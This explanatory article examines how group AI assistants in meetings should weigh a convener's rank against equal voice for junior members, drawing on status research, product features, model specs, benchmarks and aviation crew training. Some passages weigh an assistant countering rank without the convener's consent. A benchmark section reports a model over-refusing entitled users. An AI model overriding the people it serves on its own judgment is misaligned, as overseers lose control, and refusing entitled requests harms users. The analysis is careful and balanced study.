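# AI assistants, rank and equal voice in group discussions

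## Rank, airtime and the assistant in the meeting

A group assistant is an AI system that takes part in a meeting or shared chat and serves several people at once, whereas most AI assistants answer a single user. The people in the group want different things and often differ in rank. One of them may decide the others' pay, and that person has usually called the meeting and switched the assistant on. The assistant's designers have to choose whether it follows that person's lead or counters the influence of rank by helping junior members be heard. Sociologists and psychologists had studied that influence in juries, companies and laboratories long before software was used in meetings.

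In a hypothetical 30-minute meeting, a software team of five decides whether to release a new version on Friday. The manager convened the meeting and turned on the assistant. She speaks for 16 minutes (53% of the time), a senior engineer for 7, a designer for 4, a tester for 2, and a recently hired developer, who works in her second language, for 1 (3%). An even split would give each of them 6 minutes.

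### What the minutes measure

These figures record airtime, the share of speaking time or messages that each member takes. Airtime is only loosely related to what people object to when they complain that the boss controlled the meeting, so it is hard to tell from the figures whether anything has gone wrong.

Rank is a formal position that gives one member power over others. The manager has it because the other four report to her. Status is the esteem members give one another and the competence they expect of one another, and it doesn't depend on formal position. The senior engineer manages nobody, yet when he frowns at a proposal, the designer starts to backtrack. A manager in the first week of a new job can have full rank but hardly any status.

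Influence is the difference a person makes to what the group concludes. Suppose the developer uses her single minute to report that the login page fails on older phones, and the team puts off the release. She had the most influence on the decision even though she spoke the least. Rank can also make influence differ from speaking time. If the manager settles the matter in ten seconds by saying "we release on Friday", her other fifteen minutes and fifty seconds added nothing to the outcome.

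Voice is a real chance to put one's view to the group and have it considered. If the developer spoke for the same minute but the manager replied "right, next item", the developer would have the same airtime but no voice. If the team instead weighed the fault, concluded that it affects very few customers, and released on Friday anyway, the developer would have had voice and lost the argument, which is a different grievance from never getting a hearing.

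Inclusion means that each person can take part in the manner and amount they choose, without others impeding them. The tester, with his two minutes, may have said everything he came to say. The designer spoke for twice as long, but if the senior engineer cut her off three times, she is the one with cause to complain. An assistant that sorted members by minutes would offer its help to the wrong person. (Whether the five should have equal voice at all, when one knows the code best and another answers for the result, is a further question.)

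### How status shapes talk

Speaking time is still a useful warning sign, because in groups with a job to do it tends to follow status. The classic evidence comes from mock juries. In the 1950s the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues at the University of Chicago took jurors from real jury pools, played them recordings of a trial and recorded their deliberations. A jury is a good test case because its twelve members have one vote each and none outranks another.

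In *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957), Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins sorted the jurors by occupation, from proprietors through clerical and skilled workers to laborers. Proprietors did more than an even one-twelfth share of the talking, laborers did less, and men talked more than women. Juries picked their foremen disproportionately from the proprietors and very seldom picked a woman. Afterwards, jurors were more likely to name proprietors as having helped the group. The damages that proprietors had privately favored before the discussion also predicted the jury's final award better than those favored by laborers.

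That pattern may have arisen because proprietors had more schooling and more practice at arguing, which gave the other jurors good reason to listen to them. Observing real discussions cannot rule this out.

Expectation states theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed from the 1960s on, offers a less flattering account. It applies to groups whose members share a task, want to do it well and need one another's views to do it. The theory runs as a chain:

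1. Some visible characteristic sets members apart, and the wider society already thinks more highly of one kind of person than of the other. Job title, sex, age, schooling and fluency in the language of the meeting can all play this part.
2. Members treat the characteristic as relevant to the task unless something shows them that it is not. Berger and his colleagues call this the burden of proof. Owning a shop teaches nobody what a broken leg is worth in damages, but jurors act as if it might until someone gives them grounds to think otherwise.
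3. Each member forms an expectation of how good each person's contributions will be, including their own. Where several characteristics are in play, members combine them. Most of this happens without anyone noticing it.
4. Expectations bring chances to speak. Others turn to the high-expectation member with their questions, and that member volunteers ideas more freely.
5. The chances bring influence. Others judge the same idea more kindly when it comes from that member, and when two people disagree, the one with the lower expectation gives way.

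A person who talks a lot and usually prevails then looks competent, which confirms the expectation that started the process.

Influence is the part that experimenters can measure most cleanly. In the standard experiment two people who cannot see each other look at pairs of nearly identical patterns and choose, say, the one with more white in it. Each makes a first choice, learns the partner's choice, and then makes a final one. The experimenter fakes the partner's choices so that the two seem to disagree on most trials, and counts how often the participant stays with the first answer. Berger and his colleagues model that probability as

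$$P(s) = m + q(e_p - e_o)$$

where $e_p$ is the participant's expectation of their own performance and $e_o$ the expectation they hold of the other person. The constant $m$ is how often people stay with their answer when they regard the partner as an equal, and $q$ is how strongly the gap in expectations moves them.

James Moore ran a version of this in *Status and Influence in Small Group Interactions* (1968). He told women at a junior college that their partner was either a Stanford student or a high-school student. Those who believed they were working with a high-school student stuck to their own answer more often. The partner's answers were fake in both conditions, so superior skill cannot explain the difference, as it might on a jury. Airtime cannot explain it either, because the partners never talked. So an assistant that limited all five members of the software team to six minutes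 each would not change what they expected of one another, at least at first, and the senior engineer's six minutes would still count for more than the developer's.

In a meeting with a superior, unlike in a jury, the listener can punish the speaker. People are slow to pass on bad news even to a stranger. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), after an experiment in which participants disclosed a message to someone they did not know more fully when the news was good. William Read studied communication with superiors in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), comparing what 52 managers and their own superiors each believed about the problems in the junior manager's work. The more a junior manager wanted promotion, the more the two accounts differed, especially when the junior manager did not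 trust the superior. This evidence is a correlation, and two people can disagree about a problem without either of them hiding it, but the pattern fits what most employees would say about their own reports to their superiors.

So the developer's single minute of speaking could have several causes. Perhaps nobody asks for her view and she has come to doubt that her point is worth making. Perhaps she is sure of her point but expects trouble if she makes it. Or the gaps between other people's turns may be too short for her to put a sentence together in her second language. A transcript looks much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A public invitation to speak might be what she needs if she doubts herself, but it would put her on the spot if she is afraid.

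### What group assistants do in late 2026

Microsoft's group assistant, Facilitator, works inside Teams, the company's program for meetings and chat. It does less than its name suggests. *Keep meetings focused and productive with Facilitator in Teams* (Rustemeyer, 2025) lists its functions as tracking topics and time, taking notes that every participant can edit, recording tasks, drafting documents and answering questions. Microsoft explains that it also recaps decisions and open questions halfway through the meeting and again before the end. It moderates the agenda and the time, but neither description mentions measuring airtime or drawing in a member who has gone quiet.

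Several people control whether Facilitator runs in a meeting. An administrator can allow or block it for the whole organization or for particular groups. Someone with a paid license for Copilot, Microsoft's AI subscription, then has to add it to the meeting. During the meeting, only organizers and presenters can turn it on or off. In 2026 Microsoft planned to give license holders a single toolbar switch for all meeting AI, partly so that they could turn it off when the conversation moved to sensitive topics. Everyone else would see an indicator showing whether the AI was active, according to the notice in itelio's *Microsoft Teams*.

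Microsoft also requires a license to ask Facilitator questions, though members without one can read other people's questions and the replies. If the company in the example had bought licenses only for the manager and the senior engineer, the other three would be unable to question an assistant that is supposed to serve all five.

Some of its technical limits would also affect the developer most. Facilitator's notes draw on the transcript of speech and leave out the meeting chat, as Rustemeyer noted at the launch. If the developer types a point because typing is easier for her, the notes omit it. They also cover only one spoken language per meeting and skip anything said in another. She can add what is missing by editing the notes, if she feels free to change the record of her manager's meeting.

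Apart from sending reminders, Facilitator mostly responds only when someone prompts it. Microsoft plans to add a feature that will search the web and post an answer in the chat when a participant asks a factual question and nobody responds. In a notice updated on November 12, Microsoft (2026) delayed the start of the release from December to February 2027 and said that such answers typically come less than once per meeting. A junior member whose question the others had passed over would at least get a reply, although a web search cannot explain the team's own decisions, such as why it chose Friday.

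Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, took a different approach to who can switch the assistant on. Its *Release notes* (2026) date the test version of Claude Meetings to November 12. Claude joins a Google Meet video call as a visible participant that takes notes, answers questions and builds documents while people talk. らぼまる's *Claude Meetings、ベータ開始 Claudeがビデオ会議に参加* (2026), a Japanese news item, reproduces Anthropic's wording: "Claude joins when someone adds it or has auto-join on." On this wording, that person need not be the boss, so the developer could add Claude to her manager's meeting if she had access.

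Administrators also set limits on the assistant's use in meetings. According to *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026), members on Anthropic's Team plan can invite Claude unless an administrator turns the feature off, while on the Enterprise plan an administrator must first turn it on. Claude answers in writing by default and posts a notice in the chat when it joins. It stays out of calls with outside guests unless an administrator allows it to join. On those calls it takes notes, including on guests' comments, but does not reply in the chat. *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet* (Blake, 2026) adds that users can pause or remove Claude, and that invited colleagues receive a recap by email.

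Anthropic tells users to make sure everyone on the call is comfortable with a transcript before they add Claude. Whoever wants the assistant there therefore has to ask, and a new hire will find it hard to refuse a manager. Google's *require explicit consent for take notes with Gemini recordings and transcripts* (2026) describes a firmer arrangement for the notes that Google's own AI takes in Meet. An administrator can require each participant to agree actively, but the setting is off by default.

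OpenAI tried the design that left most to the assistant's judgment, and has since withdrawn it. In ChatGPT's group chats, the model followed the conversation and decided when to respond and when to stay quiet, though members could always call on it by name. Users could also write custom instructions for each group, according to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*. Since July 9, 2026, nobody can create or join a new group chat. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* states that existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom but still accept messages elsewhere for now. Since June, Anthropic has let members of its Team and Enterprise plans tag Claude in conversations on Slack, a workplace messaging program, and hand it tasks.

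An assistant's deployer is the person or organization that installs and configures it. With these products, several people often share that role. The company's administrator decides whether the software team may have an assistant, the manager turns it on, and the two may want different things from it.

### From a private note to control of the floor

Six interventions, from gentlest to strongest, cover most of the ways designers might have an assistant respond to the imbalance in the example.

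1. A private note to the host. Fifteen minutes in, the assistant tells the manager, and nobody else, that the developer has not yet spoken. The manager can act on the note or ignore it.
2. A private question to a quiet member. The assistant asks the developer, in a message that only she can see, whether she has anything to add, and perhaps offers help with the wording. She can decline and no one will know.
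3. A public invitation. The assistant asks the developer in front of everyone what she thinks of the Friday date. The manager still runs the meeting, but the developer must now answer or be seen not answering.
4. An anonymous relay. The developer tells the assistant about the login fault, and it informs the group that one member has found a problem on older phones. The manager has to deal with an objection whose author she cannot question, though in a team of five she may well guess.
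5. The assistant's own dissent. It says, on its own account, that the test results make a Friday release unwise. Up to this point it has helped members to put their views, and now it has one of its own.
6. Control of the floor. The assistant sets the order of speakers, or cuts the manager off after six minutes. The conduct of the meeting has passed out of the convener's hands.

This order reflects how much each step takes away from the convener. Ranking the six by risk to the developer would put the public invitation near the top, because it exposes her by name. The assistant's own dissent would be near the bottom, because the manager can hardly hold it against the developer unless the manager suspects her of prompting it.

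Consent also affects how forceful an intervention by the assistant is. A manager who asks it beforehand to stop her at six minutes gives up very little control, and she can take the request back. If the assistant interrupted her on the instructions of an administrator she had never met, it would overrule her in front of her own team.

Current products are poorly suited to starting with gentle interventions. Facilitator's replies go to the whole meeting, and everyone on a call can read what Claude posts in the Meet chat. Microsoft's Copilot can answer a person privately, but only if that person asks first, and a member who is reluctant to speak may also be reluctant to ask. An assistant that can address only the whole meeting has no gentler way to bring the developer in than to call on her in front of her manager.

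## The convener's authority and its limits

Whether the assistant may call on the new developer in front of her manager depends partly on who has given it permission. In the example, the manager can assign the developer's work, decide who speaks next and switch the assistant off. In many meetings, different people hold these powers.

### Three sources of authority

Managerial authority comes with a position in the company. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon described employment as an agreement in which a worker, in return for a wage, lets the employer choose what the worker does within a certain range of tasks. The manager's authority therefore covers an instruction like "Test the login page", but arguably not "Tell the others you agree with me".

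Procedural authority is the power to run a particular discussion by setting the agenda, giving people the floor and closing items. Conveners often have it because of their rank, but a group can also grant it. Employees can't vote on their manager's orders, but under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American associations follow, two members acting together can appeal a ruling by the chair, and a majority can overturn it.

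The deployer has authority only over the assistant. They decide what it records, whom it can message and who can turn it off.

Suppose a customer hosts the call about the Friday release. The customer can cut the discussion short but can't tell the tester to work on Saturday. The manager can, although she is only a guest. Or suppose the team takes turns chairing and it is the tester's turn. He is entitled to tell the manager that her time is up, but he probably won't, because she still decides his pay.

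The deployer can be even further from the meeting. If head office installs an assistant that logs every decision and any objections, the manager runs the team and the meeting but can't change what the assistant logs. The assistant can also come from someone below the manager. Anthropic lets ordinary members add Claude to a call, so the developer could bring it to her manager's meeting and ask it to collect everyone's view on the release date. The manager could still tell it to stop, because running the meeting is the manager's job.

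The rule "follow the convener" is therefore incomplete. An instruction to let the tester finish requires procedural authority, one to assign the login fault to the designer requires managerial authority, and one to stop recording depends on what the deployer has permitted. A manager who has all three kinds of authority in most meetings may not notice when she lacks one.

### Rank in the AI companies' rules

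OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command with five levels. OpenAI's own root and system rules are the top two, followed by instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines, which context is enough to override. In a group assistant built this way, the business's configuration would normally rank above anything people type during the meeting.

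All the people in the meeting would share the user level, since the chain of command has no separate level for a user who manages the others. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but it works badly for five people. If the manager writes "close the Friday question" and the new developer then writes "please keep it open", a model applying the rule literally would follow the new developer. OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent and context of an instruction, so a model might well follow the manager instead, but it would be relying on its own judgment about how offices work.

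The rules are firmer about what an assistant may do on its own initiative. OpenAI requires it to stay within the scope agreed with the user or the business, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If it sees a reason to do more, it should ask. In one example, a user is having trouble with a peer, and the assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own. Likewise, it could send the quiet developer a private question only if that was part of the job someone had given it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but no new order of authority.

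*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should treat operators, the companies and individuals that build on it, roughly as an employee treats a manager they trust within limits. It should treat users like reasonably trusted adult members of the public. A person's role in the conversation determines which kind of principal they are, so a manager who types into the meeting chat is a user, however senior she is. If she also wrote the assistant's configuration, Claude should treat those instructions as an operator's.

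An operator can restrict what users may change, or give users more trust, up to the operator's own level. For example, a company could tell Claude that the manager's word on the agenda is final. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should need more explanation the more harm the instruction could do. Askell and colleagues also set limits that no operator can remove. An operator may not turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it is talking to, for instance by having it deceive them harmfully, demean them or collect their data illegally.

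It is less clear whether everyone in a meeting counts as a user. The constitution also describes "non-principal" humans, such as the other party in a negotiation Claude conducts for someone. Claude owes that person honesty and consideration but does not represent their interests. If the manager adds Claude to a call and the tester never addresses it, the tester could be a user or something closer to the other party in a negotiation. He has more protection if he is a user, because the list of things operators may not do was written to protect users.

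The constitution on Anthropic's website goes a little further on conversations with several users. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritize different users, and one user may have authority over a project's design while another controls its resources. This suits a company that has considered in advance how to rank its users. But neither OpenAI's chain of command nor Anthropic's account of principals provides a default ranking of users for a company that has turned the product on without configuring it.

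### Tests with people of different rank

Researchers have begun to test what models do in that situation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat it as a problem of choosing the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$$

where $U_i$ measures how well the action serves person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that this person gets. A set of rules limits which actions are permissible. In the part of their test that deals with rank, a request from a lower-ranking person never prevails over a conflicting one from a higher-ranking person. In another part, where the model has to find a meeting time that suits everybody, all participants have the same weight. So even within one test the right weights depend on the task.

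In a typical conflict, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The AI system under test sees both requests, with names and positions, and lists which ones it accepts. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

where $A$ is the set of requests it accepted and $V$ the set it should have accepted. If only the chief executive's request is valid and the system accepts both, it scores 2/3, or about 67 on the scale of 100 that the researchers use.

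Of 26 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 97.3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 only 57.1, and GPT-5.4 74.4. Formatting errors may explain some of this variation, because Yang and colleagues gave no credit for malformed answers. Models also followed instructions less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them correctly 94.2% of the time when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

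A high score on this test means the model reliably does what the senior person wants. The test doesn't measure whether the chief executive learned why the engineer objected, which is the main concern of anyone who wants an assistant to counter the effects of rank. Yang and colleagues say they don't recommend their fixed hierarchy. They want authority to rest on explicit rules that others can inspect, and they want people to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They warn that building in seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities.

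Part of the difficulty is technical. The systems tested had no separate roles for different people, so everyone's messages arrived in a single user message, with names attached as text. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the same problem in group chats, where administrators, moderators and ordinary members have different privileges but share the user role. It proposes stating each source's privilege level explicitly when the model runs, with as many levels as the situation requires. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) uses 1,080 scenarios to study whether a message's position, its role or a text label determines which instruction the model follows. Its competing sources include operators, users, files and tools, but no two people of different rank.

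Models may also defer to rank without being told to. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), two identical copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, worked together. When one was labeled a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, their rates of deference differed by 35 percentage points. With equal labels, the difference disappeared. This resembles Moore's experiment with the supposed Stanford student, except that both participants were models. It doesn't establish that a current model would discount a junior human's views, but a company that adds job titles to its assistant's instructions should check whether its assistant does.

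### The argument for deference

The case for following the convener has four premises:

1. The convener is accountable for the outcome.
2. She knows things about the people and the problem that the assistant does not.
3. She chose the tool.
4. An assistant that overrides its deployer is unpredictable.

If these hold, the assistant should follow her lead on how the meeting runs and, where it has doubts, raise them with her.

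Accountability gives the manager a good claim to make the decision, but not much of a claim to make it without hearing about the login fault. It also doesn't reliably make people think carefully. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that having to justify a decision makes people more self-critical mainly when they know they will have to do so before they make up their minds, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and face an audience interested in how they decide rather than in a particular outcome. A manager whose boss only asks whether the software shipped on Friday is far from meeting those conditions.

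The manager often does have context that the assistant lacks. She may know that the contract carries a penalty for late delivery, or that the new developer asked last week not to be put on the spot. An assistant that pressed ahead without knowing either could do real damage. But the manager's knowledge is likely to be worst where her rank keeps people from speaking openly to her, as Read's study of managers and their superiors suggested.

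Choosing the tool is the weakest of the four reasons. The manager may not have chosen it, as the head office case shows. If she did, that gives her a say over the software, but the other four people didn't choose it and can't easily leave the meeting.

The argument from predictability deserves more weight than the rest. If an assistant could set aside the manager's instructions whenever it judged that rank was distorting the discussion, it would be hard to plan around. It might mistake a friendly argument for intimidation, and could make the same mistake in thousands of meetings at once. Members would also have an incentive to complain of being silenced to win it over. OpenAI's rule about agreed scope reflects this kind of worry.

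But the premise counts only against improvisation. An assistant that asks before every release decision whether anyone knows of a reason to wait is perfectly predictable, and it would help the developer. An obedient assistant is also not always predictable in practice. GPT-5.2 was much worse than GPT-5.1 at working out whom to obey on Yang and colleagues' test, so a company that switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 could have seen its assistant's behavior change.

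### The argument for countering rank without consent

The opposing argument is that the assistant serves all five people in the discussion, not only the manager. The other four also talk to it and rely on its notes, and it records what they say, so it would be odd for the assistant to help the manager keep them quiet.

A defender of deference can answer that serving people is different from taking orders from them. A company lawyer helps individual employees every day, but the company is the client. The four employees also may not want this help. They may think whoever called the meeting has a special mandate to run it, or have their own reasons for saying little. So the first premise supports duties toward the other members, such as not deceiving them, more clearly than it supports a right to intervene on their behalf.

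There is fairly good evidence for the next premise, that rank suppresses information the organization needs. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) summarizes research on real meetings in which superiors tended to take the floor while others were speaking, and subordinates tended to hand it back or stay silent after a superior had spoken. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick prompted some team leaders to feel powerful and compared their teams with others. These leaders talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, which suggests that the others were deferring to the position.

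Rank is not always harmful. Lindred Greer and colleagues combined 54 studies in *Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (2018) and found that more hierarchical teams did slightly worse on average. The effect is so small that many teams must do as well or better with a hierarchy. Evidence that rank suppresses information also doesn't show that an assistant can recover it, because that depends on whether people heed the assistant.

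The third premise explains why the assistant should act without the manager's consent. It is hard for her to notice that people are withholding things from her, and if she likes getting her way, she has a reason not to look. If the assistant asked her permission to counter the influence of her rank, she would be the one deciding whether to limit her own influence.

The point about the manager is reasonable, but someone else's consent may still be necessary. She has a boss, and the company has policies. People above her who want to hear about faults before customers do can give the assistant permission that she would not. The argument for countering rank is much stronger when someone with authority over the convener has agreed to it than when the assistant relies on its own judgment of the group.

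### Three instructions from the manager

The manager might tell the assistant to "draw out the quiet ones". Both arguments favor doing so, but it is hard to do well. The quiet members haven't consented to the intervention as the manager has, and a question the assistant asks on her instructions is backed by her rank. The assistant also has to decide who counts as quiet, which it can't judge from speaking time alone. It can follow the instruction by asking the whole team an open question or, if the product allows private messages, by sending one to the developer to ask whether she wants to add anything. If the manager means "find out who isn't on board", the instruction belongs with the last one below.

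"Keep this short, I will decide" is a harder case. The first half is about procedure and the second about who decides, and the manager has the right to set both. An assistant that extended the discussion or organized a vote would take a decision away from her. There is still a reason to counter the effect of rank, because the developer knows about the login fault and may now conclude that it is too late to mention it. Even in a short meeting, the assistant can ask, "Does anyone know of a reason not to release on Friday?" That takes about 20 seconds and leaves the decision with the manager. It also fits OpenAI's comparison of its model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the final decision.

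If the manager says no to the question, the assistant should usually drop it. When the company's website is down and the team is choosing between two repairs, she may be right to allow no questions at all. But if the fault is already in the assistant's notes, the assistant should tell her, because deferring to her decision doesn't justify keeping a relevant fact from her.

The third instruction is "tell me privately who disagreed". The safer reply is to summarize the objections without names, in notes that everyone can read. The argument for deference seems to support complying, since the manager was in the meeting and heard the senior engineer if he said openly that Friday was too soon. She may also have a good reason to want the names, such as asking each person for details. But she may instead want to hold the disagreement against them, and the assistant usually can't tell which.

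If people told the assistant something in confidence, it should refuse to pass on their names. The developer would not have answered a private question if she had expected her manager to see the answer, and if the assistant reported it, nobody on the team would answer another private question. The manager's interest in hearing about faults is therefore a reason not to follow her instruction. Privacy rules from OpenAI and from Askell and colleagues support the same conclusion, though neither was written for a dispute between two users.

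A refusal only helps if the assistant can keep to it. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, models guarded confidential records while unauthorized people tried to obtain them, sometimes by claiming authority they didn't have. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 overall but only 60.4 for usefulness, because it often denied information to people who were entitled to it. A manager who repeatedly asks an assistant for names is plausibly a similar case. A deployer who wants to promise confidentiality would be wise to build the assistant so that it doesn't keep the names at all.

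### Permission from above: crew resource management

Airlines had the same problem in the cockpit, and people died because of it. On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM plane, one of the airline's most senior instructors, had begun his takeoff without clearance. His first officer had stopped him from doing so moments earlier but did not object again. As the plane gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was, and nobody pressed the point.

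In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members saw that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to make him act. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, and ten people died. In 1979 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that airlines train captains in participative management and the rest of the crew in assertiveness. NASA held a workshop on the subject that year, and United started a full training program in 1981. The training became known as crew resource management (CRM), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made it compulsory for the crews of large US airlines in the 1990s.

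Captains kept the final decision under CRM, and US rules still make the pilot in command the final authority on how to operate the aircraft. The training changed what junior crew members may say, and in some versions must say. Under FAA guidance, they should ask questions, argue for the course of action they think best, and persist until there is a clear resolution. Some airlines teach a series of increasingly strong phrases, from "I'm concerned" through "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". Many also let either pilot call for a landing to be abandoned, and the pilot at the controls must then comply. If a pilot doesn't respond to two challenges, standard procedure at many airlines is for the other pilot to treat them as incapacitated and take over.

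A captain who objects to a first officer speaking up in this way is breaking the airline's rules. The first officer is following them and doesn't need the captain's consent, because the permission comes from people who outrank the captain.

It is harder to show that CRM works than its reputation suggests. Robert Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and John Wilhelm pointed out in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999) that accidents are too rare for the accident rate to show whether the training works. They relied instead on surveys and observations of crews, which showed better attitudes and behavior after training. They also found that some of the gains faded without refresher courses and that a few pilots rejected the training. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Crews generally liked the training,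 learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer.

Hospitals adopted similar methods and have better data on outcomes, because deaths after surgery are more common than plane crashes. Julia Neily and colleagues studied hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010). Staff learned to hold briefings and to challenge one another when they saw a risk. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals with the training and by 7% in 34 hospitals that had not yet received it. The researchers did not assign hospitals to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

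Permission alone doesn't make people speak. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline for *Silence That May Kill* (2012), decades after CRM began. Respondents said they had stayed silent about half the times they felt they ought to speak up. Many first officers feared harming their relationship with the captain, and flight attendants often feared punishment.

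The license is harder to write for an office meeting than for a cockpit. Pilots follow standard procedures, so a first officer can point to a number that is wrong, and everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. The software team has no agreed figure for how many faults are too many, and its members may want different things from the release.

Even so, head office could adopt the same arrangement. It could configure the assistant to ask for objections before any release decision, tell all managers that it will, and prevent them from turning the question off. The assistant would then counter the influence of the manager's rank without overriding its deployer, and the objection about unpredictability would no longer apply. The developer might still say nothing, as the airline survey suggests, so head office would also have to protect people who raise objections.

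### What no convener can authorize

The manager has no authority to give some instructions because the company itself has no right to carry them out. Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. An assistant that told the manager the tester sounded resentful would break the ban, but on the Commission's reading it could classify the wording of his chat messages as negative. The ban has no exception for consent, so the team could not agree to waive it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

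The Act also obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system in the workplace. An assistant intended for monitoring and evaluating employees, for example by scoring their participation for an annual appraisal, would fall into that class, but one that only takes minutes normally would not. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the Council backed December 2, 2027, as the new date for systems of this kind. Employers should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not the 2024 version.

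European data protection law already covers the private list of dissenters. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that records a meeting to produce minutes can't freely reuse the recording for an incompatible purpose. Regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as valid, because employees can seldom refuse without risk. The list is also personal data about the people on it, so the developer could ask her employer for a copy of what it holds about her. With some exceptions, the employer would have to comply, so the manager can't count on the list staying private.

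American law has no general equivalent, but it protects some kinds of disagreement. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees who aren't supervisors act together over their working conditions. If the tester and the designer had jointly objected to working the weekend before the release, the company could not lawfully have punished them for it. Using the assistant to monitor such conversations could also be unlawful, even if no one was punished.

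In some countries, employees' elected representatives have a say in whether the assistant is used in meetings at all. German works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court has long held that this covers any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A company with a works council must reach an agreement with it before introducing such a system, and if they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. French works councils have only a right to be consulted, but this can still stop a project. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before the consultation was over.

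The German right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT at a company where employees used it through private accounts. The court found that the employer had no means of monitoring employees, because it could not see what they typed. A group assistant that stores a transcript under each speaker's name does give the employer a way to monitor them.

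## Neutrality and loyalty among chairs, facilitators and mediators

Chairs, facilitators and mediators ran discussions between people of unequal power long before software did, and their professions have written rules on whom they serve. Designers of group assistants now face the same problem as these professions: whoever arranges a discussion, and often pays for help with it, usually has a stake in how it ends.

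### What the professions require

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Robert's Rules of Order, to stay impartial, the chair of a large assembly does not propose motions or join the debate while presiding. The chair votes only when the vote is by ballot or when the chair's vote would change the result, for instance by breaking a tie. In committees and on boards of up to about a dozen people, the chair may propose motions, debate and vote like any other member.

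The software team is small enough for the looser rule, so its manager could both run the meeting and argue for Friday. But board members can outvote their chair, and the chair doesn't set their pay. Jurassic Parliament, a firm that trains boards in procedure, recommends that the chair speak and vote last even on small boards.

Robert's Rules also give the chair less control than many people assume. An agenda binds the meeting only once the members have adopted it, and cutting off debate normally takes a two-thirds vote. The minutes should record what the meeting did, not what people said, whereas AI note-takers summarize the discussion. The developer would have less to fear from traditional minutes, but they would also omit her warning about the login page.

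Organizations hire professional facilitators to run workshops and difficult meetings. Under the International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values and Code of Ethics* (2004), facilitators manage the process, stay impartial toward the content and try to limit their own influence on the result. If they know something the group needs but lacks, they may offer it after explaining that they are changing roles. They also agree to draw out everyone's perspective, so helping a quiet member doesn't count as taking sides. They may not report individual members' opinions without consent, even inside the client's organization, so they would have to refuse a manager who asked privately who had disagreed with her.

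Mediators help the parties to a dispute find a settlement they all accept. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution require mediators to be impartial, meaning free from favoritism, bias or prejudice. A mediator who can't stay impartial must withdraw. Mediators must also respect the parties' self-determination, their right to reach a voluntary decision through free and informed choices. If a party has difficulty taking part, the mediator should look for adjustments that would let them participate.

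The 2005 text is still in use, and the Pennsylvania Bar Association endorsed it in May 2025. The *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), from AFCC, an association of family court professionals, updates a separate set of standards.

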